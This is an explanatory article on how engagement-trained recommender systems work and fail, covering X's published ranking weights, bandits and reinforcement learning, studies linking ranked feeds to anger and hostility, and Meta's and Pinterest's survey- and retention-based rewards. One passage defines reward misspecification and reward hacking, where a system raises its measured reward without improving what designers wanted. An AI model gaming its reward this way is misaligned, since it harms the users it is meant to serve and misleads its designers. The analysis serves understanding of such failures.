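# Safety and robustness of data-driven recommender systems in online retail and social media

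## How a recommender system learns from the people it serves

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, using predictions learned from data. Such systems choose the posts in a social media feed, the next video in an app and the products on a shop's front page. They learn mostly from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Facebook infers people's interests from the posts they like and comment on, what they watch and thousands of other signals, according to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026). Users can now also type requests in their own words, which a language model feeds into the ranking within the same session, while the system continues to learn from engagement.

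Online shops use much the same kind of recommender system as social platforms, but they recommend products instead of posts. A product has a price, may go out of stock and can stay on sale for years, while most posts are stale within a day or two. A shop records searches, baskets, purchases, ratings and returns. A purchase is better evidence of what someone wants than a like, because it costs the buyer money, but there are far fewer purchases to learn from. A shop earns a margin or commission on each sale and often sells sponsored placements too. Most social platforms are free to use and sell advertising, so they tend to earn more the longer people stay.

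A recommender system is safe if it avoids harming users and other people, and robust if it keeps working acceptably when the data, the users or the attackers change. A system can have one property without the other. A feed that keeps showing casino videos to a compulsive gambler, despite changes in fashion and attempts at manipulation, is robust but unsafe. A shop's ranking may do no harm in an ordinary week but lack robustness, so that it puts a dangerous charger at the top after a seller buys three hundred fake reviews.

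### One request, from start to finish

X, formerly Twitter, has published unusually detailed information about its working recommender system. In January 2026 it put code for its For You feed, the default view in the app, on GitHub under an open licence (PPC Land, 2026). Larger releases followed in May and August. The notes X published with the January code describe what happens when someone opens the feed.

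The software first fetches the user's recent engagement and the list of accounts they follow. It then narrows an enormous pool of posts to a manageable number, a step known as retrieval. A component named Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts. Another, Phoenix, finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It uses one neural network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers (an embedding) and a second to do the same for each post. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a measure of similarity. Suppose a user's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), where the first number tracks football and the second cooking. A match report at (0.8, 0.2) gets 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and a recipe at (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so Phoenix selects the match report. Real embeddings are much longer, and nobody assigns meanings to the entries.

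Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked authors or contain muted words. The remaining posts go to the ranking half of Phoenix, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) that X adapted from its sister company's Grok-1. For each post, it outputs a separate probability for each of fifteen actions the user might take, including liking, replying, muting the author and reporting the post. X also prevents the candidate posts from influencing one another inside the network, so a post's score does not depend on the others in the batch.

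A formula then combines the probabilities into one score, which the system adjusts in several ways. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes these adjustments by tracing a request through the August code. An author's first post keeps 100% of its score, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and later posts never less than 25% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ after k earlier posts). Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The system can raise one little-seen post by a small account to about fifteenth or sixteenth place, and a final reshuffle separates posts that are too alike. From a few thousand candidates, the system selects fifty posts and shows thirty-five, keeping the other fifteen to replace any that fail a last check for spam, violence and the like.

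As the person scrolls, the system logs what they do. Each showing of a post usually becomes a training example that combines the person's history, the post, and the actions they did or did not take. Retraining adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its probabilities better fit the new log, and the updated model serves the next round of requests. Because the log holds responses only to posts that the system selected, the system partly determines its own training data.

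Designers decide which responses count. According to comments in X's August code, as summarised by Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a negative reaction affects ranking only if the post reached that person in the home feed. Mass reports from people who found a post through a link shared in a chat should therefore have little effect through the ranking formula. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rightly cautions that coordinated reports might still act through moderation or other systems outside the formula.

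### The score is a weighted sum

The usual formula is

score = w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(reply) + w₃·P(repost) + …

where each P is the model's estimate for this user and this post, and each w is a weight. The model learns the probabilities from data. People choose the weights.

In January X published the formula without the weights. The August code contained them, and Antipov lists the main ones: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested", and −234 for a report. The following example applies these weights to two posts with invented probabilities and omits other actions.

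| Action | Weight | Holiday photo: chance | Adds | Political quarrel: chance | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 | 4% | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.0500 | 4% | 0.2000 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.1% | 0.0200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.0432 | 0.2% | −0.0864 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.0023 | 0.002% | −0.0047 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0745** | | **0.1489** |

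The quarrel scores twice as high as the photo, although this user is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to dismiss it. If the reply weight is cut from 5 to 1, the photo's score drops to 0.0345 and the quarrel's to −0.0111, so the photo ranks first. The predictions are the same in both cases, and only a number in a configuration file has changed. Experiments are needed to show how high reply weights affect a real feed.

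The table also shows that the weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will act. The formula does not count likes or reports already received, so people were wrong to conclude after the August release that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). X added a comment to the code the next day to explain this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to affect the score, and even then its effect in the example is small.

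For viewing time, the model predicts a number of seconds rather than a probability. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the August weight at 0.004 per second. If the seconds enter the sum without rescaling, ten predicted seconds would add 0.04, nearly as much as a 10% chance of a like, so the size of a weight alone is a poor guide to its influence. In October, Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts viewing time and a retrieval model that looks for posts people read to the end, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. X did not disclose how much either counts relative to the older signals.

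In its notes, X claims to have removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics, but this claim applies to how the system judges relevance. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that the May code still used a weighted sum over 22 actions, tuned by engineers. By August, the sum included a special case, also written by engineers rather than learned by a model, that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for an original post when the user and the poster follow each other.

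The weights also keep changing. The Knight First Amendment Institute made this point about Twitter's 2023 release, whose published weights had already changed once by the time the Institute's analysis appeared. Mick, an X user who reads each release of the current system with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, and presents this as a stiffer penalty. The penalty did grow in absolute terms, but the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months, so the penalty fell from 86 likes to 79. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, so a change to one weight means little without the others.

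### What the published code leaves out

In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the January release did not offer the kind of openness that would help anyone understand the platform. It lacked the weights and any account of which interactions had trained the model. In May, X (2026) added a small pre-trained version of Phoenix that outsiders could run, along with code for classifying content and placing advertisements. The weights were still missing, and Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the code referred to more than sixty named settings in a missing module.

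X's August release addressed much of this. The codebase grew ten- to fifteenfold, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. It now included the weights, the filters and, according to Antipov, the code that trains Phoenix. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said it aimed to let people "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach".

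X's published ranking code leaves out important parts. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that X withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers cannot study them. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) found the same reason given in the code, next to a loader for prompts that X had removed. Those prompts instruct a spam classifier that can set a reply's score to zero. The larger omission is the full production version of Phoenix. Without it, an outsider can read that a reply carries a weight of 5 but cannot compute the chance that a given user will reply to a given post, and the ranking depends on that chance. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the live site runs the published code.

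### Three ways of learning

According to X, Phoenix learns by supervised prediction. It is trained on past showings with known outcomes, and the penalty for each prediction is larger the less likely the model rated the actual outcome. If the model gave a like a 4% chance and the user liked the post, the penalty is −ln 0.04, about 3.2; if the user did not, it is −ln 0.96, about 0.04. Minimising the total penalty over a vast number of showings moves the predicted probabilities toward the observed frequencies. The model does not change between retrainings, and the system shows whatever scores best. It does not show posts in order to learn about them, so a post that the model wrongly rates at 1% may never appear, and then no data arrive to correct the error.

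Bandit algorithms address that problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts, who has to learn which is best while paying for every pull. A bandit algorithm updates its estimates as responses come in and deliberately shows some items it has little data on, which is called exploration. Suppose one post has 100 likes from 1,000 showings and another has 1 like from 10. Both have a like rate of 10%, but the second figure is close to a guess. A common method, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible like rate at random for each post, from a narrow range for the first and a wide range for the second, and shows the post with the higher draw. If the algorithm initially treats all like rates as equally likely, the second post wins about seven draws in ten. If few people then like that post, its range soon narrows around a low value and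 the algorithm rarely shows it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X's August code has an optional mode of this kind for new posts, switched off by default.

A standard bandit treats every choice as a fresh one. It is myopic: it maximises the immediate response to each recommendation and ignores what the recommendation does to later ones. Reinforcement learning drops that restriction. It trains a policy, the rule by which the system decides what to show in a given situation, to maximise a running total

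r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Each r is a reward, which the system is trained to maximize, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a sensational clip earns a reward of 1 today but the viewer stays away tomorrow, while the first episode of a series earns 0.6 today and brings the viewer back for 0.8 tomorrow. A myopic system, which maximizes only today's reward, picks the clip. Reinforcement learning with γ at 0.9 picks the series because its total value is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.32, compared with 1 for the clip.

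This is probably an improvement for a viewer who enjoys the series, but it is much harder to do. The effect of one recommendation on next week's behaviour is small and hard to separate from the effects of everything else the person saw, and engineers can learn little from the old policy's logs about sequences it never produced. The sum is also the same whether a viewer returns because the series was good or because the recommendations changed what they want.

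In practice, these categories overlap. A platform may rank items with a supervised model, use a bandit algorithm to fill a few slots, and tune the weights based on long-run results, which amounts to a slow reinforcement learning loop that includes people.

### Recommenders that write out identifiers

All of this assumes a pipeline that fetches candidates and then scores them. A newer design, the generative recommender, merges the two steps. It generates the next item from a user's history, much as a language model generates the next word from the preceding text.

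Each item first needs an identifier that the model can generate. A typical method compresses the item's content into a short string of codes, ordered from coarse to fine, so two pasta recipes might be 17-203-88 and 17-203-91. Three codes with 256 possible values each give about 16.8 million combinations. The model trains on sequences of items that people watched or bought, learning to predict the next code from those before it. When a user requests recommendations, the model generates 17, then 203, then 88, keeping several promising strings at each step, and recommends the items that match the finished strings. Because a new item gets its codes from its content, the model can place it near similar items before anyone has clicked on it. The model could also generate a string that matches no item, so engineers permit only codes that can lead to an existing item.

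X's Phoenix descends from a language model, but it outputs probabilities of actions for posts that a separate step has already found, so it is not generative in this sense. A generative recommender can work without that explicit score. There is then no list of weights to publish or argue over, and the operator makes the value judgment during training instead. A model that only learns to continue people's histories will reproduce what they did under the previous recommender. To steer it toward anything else, the operator has to supply a reward, and most platforms already have one in the form of a weighted sum of likes, replies and watch time.

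## Engagement as the reward, and how it departs from what users value

Platforms use engagement as the reward largely because they have so much data on it. Every session records taps, pauses and replies with almost no effort from anyone, whereas a question such as "Was this worth your time?" interrupts people, and most of them ignore it. Engagement also suits a business that sells advertising, and it is some evidence of what people like, since a person who watches forty pottery videos in a month probably likes pottery.

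The trouble is that one action can have opposite meanings. Take two invented posts. Post A has a 10% chance of a like from a certain user and a 2% chance of a reply. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10 (the same ratio as in X's August code), the scores are

A: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.30
B: 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.54

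B wins, and it wins even if every reply to it is furious.

The fault lies in the reward, even if the model estimates both probabilities perfectly. A more accurate model would only make the system choose B more reliably. Researchers call this reward misspecification, meaning that the reward differs from what the designers or users want, so raising it can do harm. They call it reward hacking when a system raises its measured reward without improving what the designers hoped to measure.

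Ranking also magnifies small faults in a reward, because it keeps only the top of a very long list. Suppose a feed has room for 35 of 2,000 candidate posts, and 20 of the candidates (1%) would draw the user into arguments they later regret. If those 20 score highest, they take 20 of the 35 places. A reward can therefore match what people value quite well across all posts and still match it badly across the few that users see.

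### Chips, salad and the length of a visit

Engagement can differ from what users value even when a platform's only goal is to please them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled such a platform mathematically. They begin with a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill.

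In the model, each user has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a reflective side, called system 2. The user views items one at a time. With probability p, an item hooks the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. While it is still interested, it gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it remains interested with probability q.

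A visit then has two parts. For an average of 1/(1 − q) items the reflective side gains v − W each time. After that it has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive side. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. Adding the parts gives

value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The paper calls p "moreishness". A higher p lengthens the visit and, if nothing else changes, lowers its value. The following figures use W = 1 and v = 1.3.

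| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 2.0 |
| More moreish still | 0.75 | 0.90 | 13 | 0 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0 | 0.923 | 13 | 3.9 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits records 13 items in both of the last two rows and cannot tell them apart. If it treats longer visits as a sign of satisfaction and raises p slightly above 0.75, the value of a visit turns negative and the user stops coming. In the platform's data, engagement rises steadily and then the user quits "cold turkey" for no apparent reason.

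More moreish content is often also more enjoyable, so it isn't always worse for the user. Suppose v rises with p, as 1.3 + 0.4p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 lifts the value of a visit from 3 to 4 and its length from 10 items to 11, so engagement and value rise together up to that point. Beyond it the value falls while the length keeps growing, to about 16.5 items at p = 0.87, where the value reaches zero. A platform maximising the length of visits would choose p = 0.87. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever v rises linearly with p, the value of a visit is zero at the p that maximises engagement.

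Engagement and what users value can differ even without impulse. With p at zero throughout, content worth 1.1 per item that holds interest for 20 items keeps users twice as long as the ten items at the starting point, but the visit is worth 2 to them instead of 3.

The proof generously assumes that users know what a typical visit is worth to them and stay away when that value is negative. Real people may misjudge it and keep returning, which would be a worse outcome than any in the table. The model also gives no weight to impulsive pleasure. Someone who considers laughing at a silly clip a benefit in itself, however the user later judges it, would value those extra items above zero. The model shows only that engagement and value can diverge, and how often they do has to be measured.

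### YouTube in 2012 and Facebook in 2018

Platforms have long known that a poor measure of engagement attracts poor content. YouTube's early recommender system relied heavily on clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Around 2011–12 the company moved to watch time and session length. Suppose 20% of people shown a misleading clip click it and leave after 10 seconds, while 5% of people shown an honest one click it and watch for four minutes. The misleading clip gets more clicks, but it averages 2 seconds of viewing each time it is shown (0.20 × 10), compared with 12 seconds for the honest one (0.05 × 240).

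Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe two explanations for YouTube's switch to watch time: it better reflects whether a video met viewers' expectations, and longer sessions contain more advertising. Both can be true, and either would have led YouTube to the same decision. The switch addressed clips that disappoint within seconds, but not clips that people watch to the end and then regret watching.

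In January 2018, Facebook announced in a post titled "Bringing People Closer Together" that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and reactions, over passive scrolling. The idea was reasonable, since people comment on their friends' news, but they also comment on their opponents. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the political out-group, the side a person opposes, drew particularly many comments and reactions, above all the "angry" reaction. They concluded that the change may have helped to spread hostile posts.

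Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in September 2021. The documents showed that the new formula gave a like 1 point, a reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook's own researchers had warned that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts toward outrage in response, and some European parties had told the company that they now posted more negative material because of the change. This testimony is good evidence that people adapted to the reward, but it cannot show how much the formula increased anger in the feed, since Facebook changed it for everyone and politics was also changing.

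### What Twitter's ranking added

To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers need to know what the same person would have seen without it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made this comparison without Twitter's help. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed (a reverse-chronological feed). Participants read both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If they thought a tweet was political, they also judged whether it expressed hostility toward the other side and reported how it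 made them feel about that side.

Earlier work had found that angry posts get more engagement, but this could have been because people choose to follow angry accounts. Here, both lists started from the accounts the same person had chosen to follow.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation, or SD, measures how much the answers usually vary). Among political tweets the difference was 0.75 SD. Readers also felt angrier, by 0.27 SD. Hostility toward the other political side rose by 0.24 SD, and readers felt 0.17 SD worse about that side after reading. In an earlier write-up of the study, 62% of the political tweets in the ranked set expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%.

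The ranked tweets also made readers feel somewhat happier (0.12 SD), and readers wanted to see them slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 SD). But when the tweets were political, readers wanted the ranked ones less, by 0.18 SD. They therefore probably preferred the algorithm's non-political choices to the chronological ones, although part of the overall gain could come from a different mix of political and other tweets in the two feeds.

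Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So for political tweets, the formula raised its reward while giving readers less of what they told the researchers they wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows for this pattern.

The participants in this comparison were crowd-workers, younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and reading twenty tweets in a survey is not much like an evening's scrolling. Feelings recorded straight after reading a tweet may also fade, and testing whether ranked feeds change political attitudes would take longer experiments. The comparison may also understate the ranking's full influence, because the ranking had already partly shaped the chronological tweets. People find some of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed, and those who post learn to write what it favours.

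This also happens outside Twitter. In a study described by the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, researchers built three feeds on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders supply ranking algorithms, and assigned each of 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of them around the 2024 American election. The feed that ranked by engagement increased moral outrage and political content. Because the researchers wrote the algorithm themselves, this effect is harder to attribute to a peculiarity of Twitter's code.

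### Replies, and X's answer

If the formula treats all engagement as approval, the damage should come mainly from actions that people also take when they disapprove. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this happens on X. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and measured how much each person cared about 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts by the accounts each person followed, then estimated which values made one of these posts more likely to appear in the For You feed.

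They compared the resulting orders of values with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. For example, if a person's most important value out of four moves to the bottom and the other three stay in order, the correlation is −0.2.

| How well a person's own values matched… | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
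| values the feed amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| the same, in a repeat study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| values in posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| values in posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

Posts from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well (0.30), with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. The feed's selection from those posts went against people's values overall (−0.15). For Republicans the mismatch was tiny, and it became a slight match in the repeat study, so the finding applies mainly to Democrats.

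People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but this pattern was weak or absent for replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet the code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues therefore propose a feedback loop in which a Democrat argues with a post, the model predicts more replies from them to similar posts, and the feed shows them more posts to argue with. On this account, Republicans see fewer posts that they want to argue with because the most popular posts on X tend to express values closer to theirs.

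The loop is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not test it experimentally. Their data on individual behaviour are also thin. They had 961 labelled acts of engagement from 149 people, so if 6.8% of those were replies, the figures for replies are based on about 65 replies. The feed also amplified tradition, rule-following and security while demoting caring and concern for others. If Democrats tend to rank the amplified values lower than Republicans do, that alone could produce some of the gap between the parties, even without angry replies. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the result in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement, showed the opposite.

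This measure is also open to objection, because a mismatch between a user's values and those in a post does not prove that the feed failed the user. Someone who cares deeply about nature may want to see a post that sneers at conservation in order to answer it. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking users about each tweet directly. Their result for political tweets agrees with the other study's, so together the two make a stronger case than either could alone.

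X did not dispute the mechanism. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied publicly the day after the study came out. Bier wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke people into angry replies), and that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. "This is no longer true," Bier added, saying that a month earlier X had given that prediction a "15x boost" when the post came from a friend, which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

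There is good evidence that X made the change. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reported Bier's announcement of it in July, before the study appeared. The change matches the special case for mutual follows in the August code, which *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) both describe. However, going from 5 to 20 is a fourfold boost, not a fifteenfold one. 404 Media quotes no figures for the tenfold drop in ragebait beyond Bier's statement, and Bier did not explain how X measured it.

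Suppose that, of the two posts from the start of this section, A comes from a friend and B, the quarrel, comes from a stranger. Under X's August weights, including the 25% cut for strangers' posts, A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.15 before the boost and B scores 0.75 × (0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.20, so B ranks first. After the boost, A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.45 and ranks well above B. But if a friend had posted B, it would now score 0.5 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.02, more than twice as much as A. The formula favours friends over strangers but still counts warm and angry replies the same. People whose friends seldom post, or who have no mutual follows, will notice little difference.

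Bier's claim may well be right, since friends probably provoke each other less than strangers do. Either way, Epstein and colleagues' correlations describe the feed of autumn 2024 and should not be quoted as a measurement of the present one.

### Behaviour against stated wishes

Defenders of engagement can cite much of this evidence. Economists have usually trusted what people choose over what they tell an interviewer, because choosing means giving something up. Gamba and colleagues note that records of behaviour are also far more plentiful than ratings and don't depend on what a person means by "three stars". On X, likes and reposts matched people's values quite well. On Twitter, readers liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall. A platform that discarded engagement data would need another way to choose among thousands of posts.

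The defence that engagement reveals preference holds for some kinds of behaviour and fails for others. If it always held, a ranking that increased the time people spent should also have made them want to see such posts more. They wanted to see tweets in general only very slightly more, and political tweets less. A defender can answer that the survey is at fault because people enjoy a quarrel but would rather not admit it, and no survey can rule this out.

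But people's actions also conflict with each other. The same X users who replied to posts at odds with their values had chosen to follow accounts that matched those values. Following an account is also an action, usually done more calmly and with the future in mind, and it takes a tap just as a reply does. Trusting what people do therefore doesn't settle which actions should count. Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives a reason to put more trust in choices people make in advance, such as whether to open the app, than in whether they look at one more item once they are there.

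Surveys can also mislead. People may give the answer that sounds respectable or tire of the questions, and those who agree to answer may differ from those who don't. Milli and colleagues found a less obvious problem when they used survey answers as a reward. They took the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated, gave each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. The new feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranking. But the hostility fell almost entirely because the new feed dropped attacks on the reader's own side, along with many posts by the other side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers felt no better about that side.

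So people asked for less abuse of their own side but kept the abuse of the other side, as might be expected when each person is asked separately. The small pool may partly explain this result, since there were only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, and there may have been few civil posts from opponents to promote. Many tweets also had tied scores. When the researchers broke the ties in favour of tweets without hostility toward the other side, instead of at random, the feed contained far less of that hostility and did not show people more of their own side's posts.

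## Surveys, retention and learned models as replacement rewards

Milli and colleagues could rank tweets by survey answers because each participant had rated every tweet in the pool. A platform has survey answers for only a tiny share of the items it shows. To use them as a reward, it has to predict the answers for the rest, which introduces new errors.

### Asking viewers about a video

In January 2026, Meta described how it does this for Reels, Facebook's short videos, with a model named after its User True Interest Survey (UTIS). The app picks viewing sessions at random and asks one question about a video the person has just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta collects thousands of answers a day.

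Users who answer surveys differ from those who don't, so Meta weights the answers. Suppose the app asks 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users whether a video matched their interests. Among the heavy users, 100 answer and 70 of them say yes. Among the light users, 20 answer and 6 of them say yes. The unweighted result is 76 out of 120, or 63%. If each heavy user's answer counts 10 times and each light user's counts 50 times, each group's answers represent all 1,000 people asked, and the result is 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%.

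*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, describes a correction of this kind. The researchers estimate each person's chance of answering from age group, region, time on the platform and activity, then adjust the weights until those who answered resemble the rest in these respects. This can't correct for anything the platform doesn't record. If the light users who dislike their feed are the ones who swipe the question away, giving extra weight to the light users who answer still leaves the result too favourable.

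Meta then reduces the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict a yes. Its inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions and new features of the user and the video, so much of what it learns is a new way of combining engagement predictions. Survey answers help set the weights in this combination, whereas X's engineers choose the weights in their formula by hand.

Meta uses the resulting probability as another input to its final ranking formula. Videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost, and those with low predicted interest move down. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, at retrieval, to reorder its profile of a user's interests and fetch more candidates that match the top interests.

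To measure the improvement, Meta compared UTIS with its earlier rules of thumb, using survey answers as the standard.

| Measure | Earlier rules | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: of the videos picked as matches, the share that viewers called matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: of the videos that viewers called matches, the share picked | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: of all videos, the share sorted correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |

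The figure comparable to 48.3% is therefore 63.2%. Accounts that report a rise from 48.3% to "over 70%" are probably comparing the old precision with the new accuracy.

These numbers are consistent only if about 39% of the rated videos were matches. Picking videos at random would then give a precision of 39%, and calling every video a mismatch would give an accuracy of 61%, slightly higher than that of the earlier rules. Out of 1,000 rated videos, about 393 would be matches. The earlier rules would pick 369 videos, of which 178 would be matches, while UTIS would pick 411, of which 260 would be matches. This is a large improvement, but more than a third of UTIS's picks would still be wrong.

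Those results are all from offline tests. In a live A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Since the model is designed to predict these ratings, this mainly shows that it works as intended. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta reports that retention improved with every use of the model it deployed. Because survey ratings and engagement improved together, the test can't show what Meta would do with a change that people preferred but that reduced viewing time.

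The wording of the survey question also matters. A compulsive gambler could truthfully answer that casino videos match their interests "a great deal", so a recommender that predicted this answer perfectly would still produce a harmful feed.

### Asking whether people will come back

Bakhshi and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the app for "more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. Separate samples of people answered either the UTIS question or "Was this video worth your time?"

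The researchers then tested whether each survey answer helped predict if someone would watch videos the next day. A model that used only past behaviour and similar data was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer to the question about returning raised this to 83.0%. Adding the answer about interests gave 78.2% and the one about time gave 78.0%, neither a significant improvement. This doesn't make those two questions worse, since people's forecasts of whether they will return should predict returning. A question about whether a video was worth the time may be useful precisely where return visits are a poor measure of that.

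To use the answers in ranking, the team trained a model to predict them. A video gets a boost if the predicted chance of a "likely" or "very likely" answer is above 0.76, and a demotion if it is below 0.38. The demotion grows with the shortfall, so a video at 0.10 drops 3.5 times as much as one at 0.30. Videos between the two thresholds keep their scores.

In a 14-day live test, presses of "not interested" fell by 2.6% and reported content fell by 1.36%, while sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026), or three extra sessions in every 10,000. The paper gives these changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another, but percentages make more sense because sessions per user is a count.

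The survey question predicts well whether people will return to the app, but using it in the ranking did little to make them return. One reason is that the five-point gain in prediction came from people's actual answers, while the ranking uses only predicted answers. Some of the gain may also reflect the person more than the video. Someone who loves the app may answer "very likely" whatever they have just watched. That answer helps predict who will return, but the ranking needs a prediction of which video would make the same person more likely to return.

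### Return visits as the reward

A platform could also skip the survey and reward return visits directly, but these supply very little data. A person who scrolls past 200 posts in a day produces 200 records of how they responded, but only one record of whether they came back the next day. The data also arrives late. A platform may retrain its ranking model many times before it knows whether someone stayed for a month.

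Attribution is even harder because people return for reasons unrelated to yesterday's feed, such as a message from a friend or a long train journey. If one better recommendation raises the chance of returning from 60% to 60.1%, a standard experiment needs nearly 3.8 million people in each group to detect the difference reliably. A ranking model would need equally precise estimates for every kind of post.

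Pinterest, where people collect images ("Pins") for projects such as a new kitchen, looks instead for earlier behaviour that predicts whether users will return. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) took users who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks and recorded what they did on a given day. About 4% of these users then became regulars, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers built about a thousand candidate signals from 174 basic measures of activity and trained a model to pick out the 4%. Given one user who became a regular and one who didn't, the model ranked the future regular higher 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

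Raw counts were misleading because they rise whenever someone scrolls more. A user who normally sees 100 Pins and saves 3 might see 400 today and save 8. The count has more than doubled, but the rate has fallen from 3% to 2%. When the researchers compared each person's rate with their own recent rate, clicks on Pins and light browsing across many topics changed from good signs to bad ones. Saving Pins and exploring from one Pin to related ones remained good signs.

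These are still correlations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has just bought a house may save many posts about kitchens and return every day. The purchase explains both behaviors, so getting another user to save more posts would not necessarily make them return more often.

Pinterest built several rewards on these findings. One adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation, giving less weight to later ones. Another favours Pins that draw engagement from people whose established interests lie elsewhere. Pinterest also penalises Pins that people open and abandon almost at once. The ranking model predicts most of these outcomes alongside immediate ones such as clicks, and engineers choose weights that improve retention while holding immediate engagement steady.

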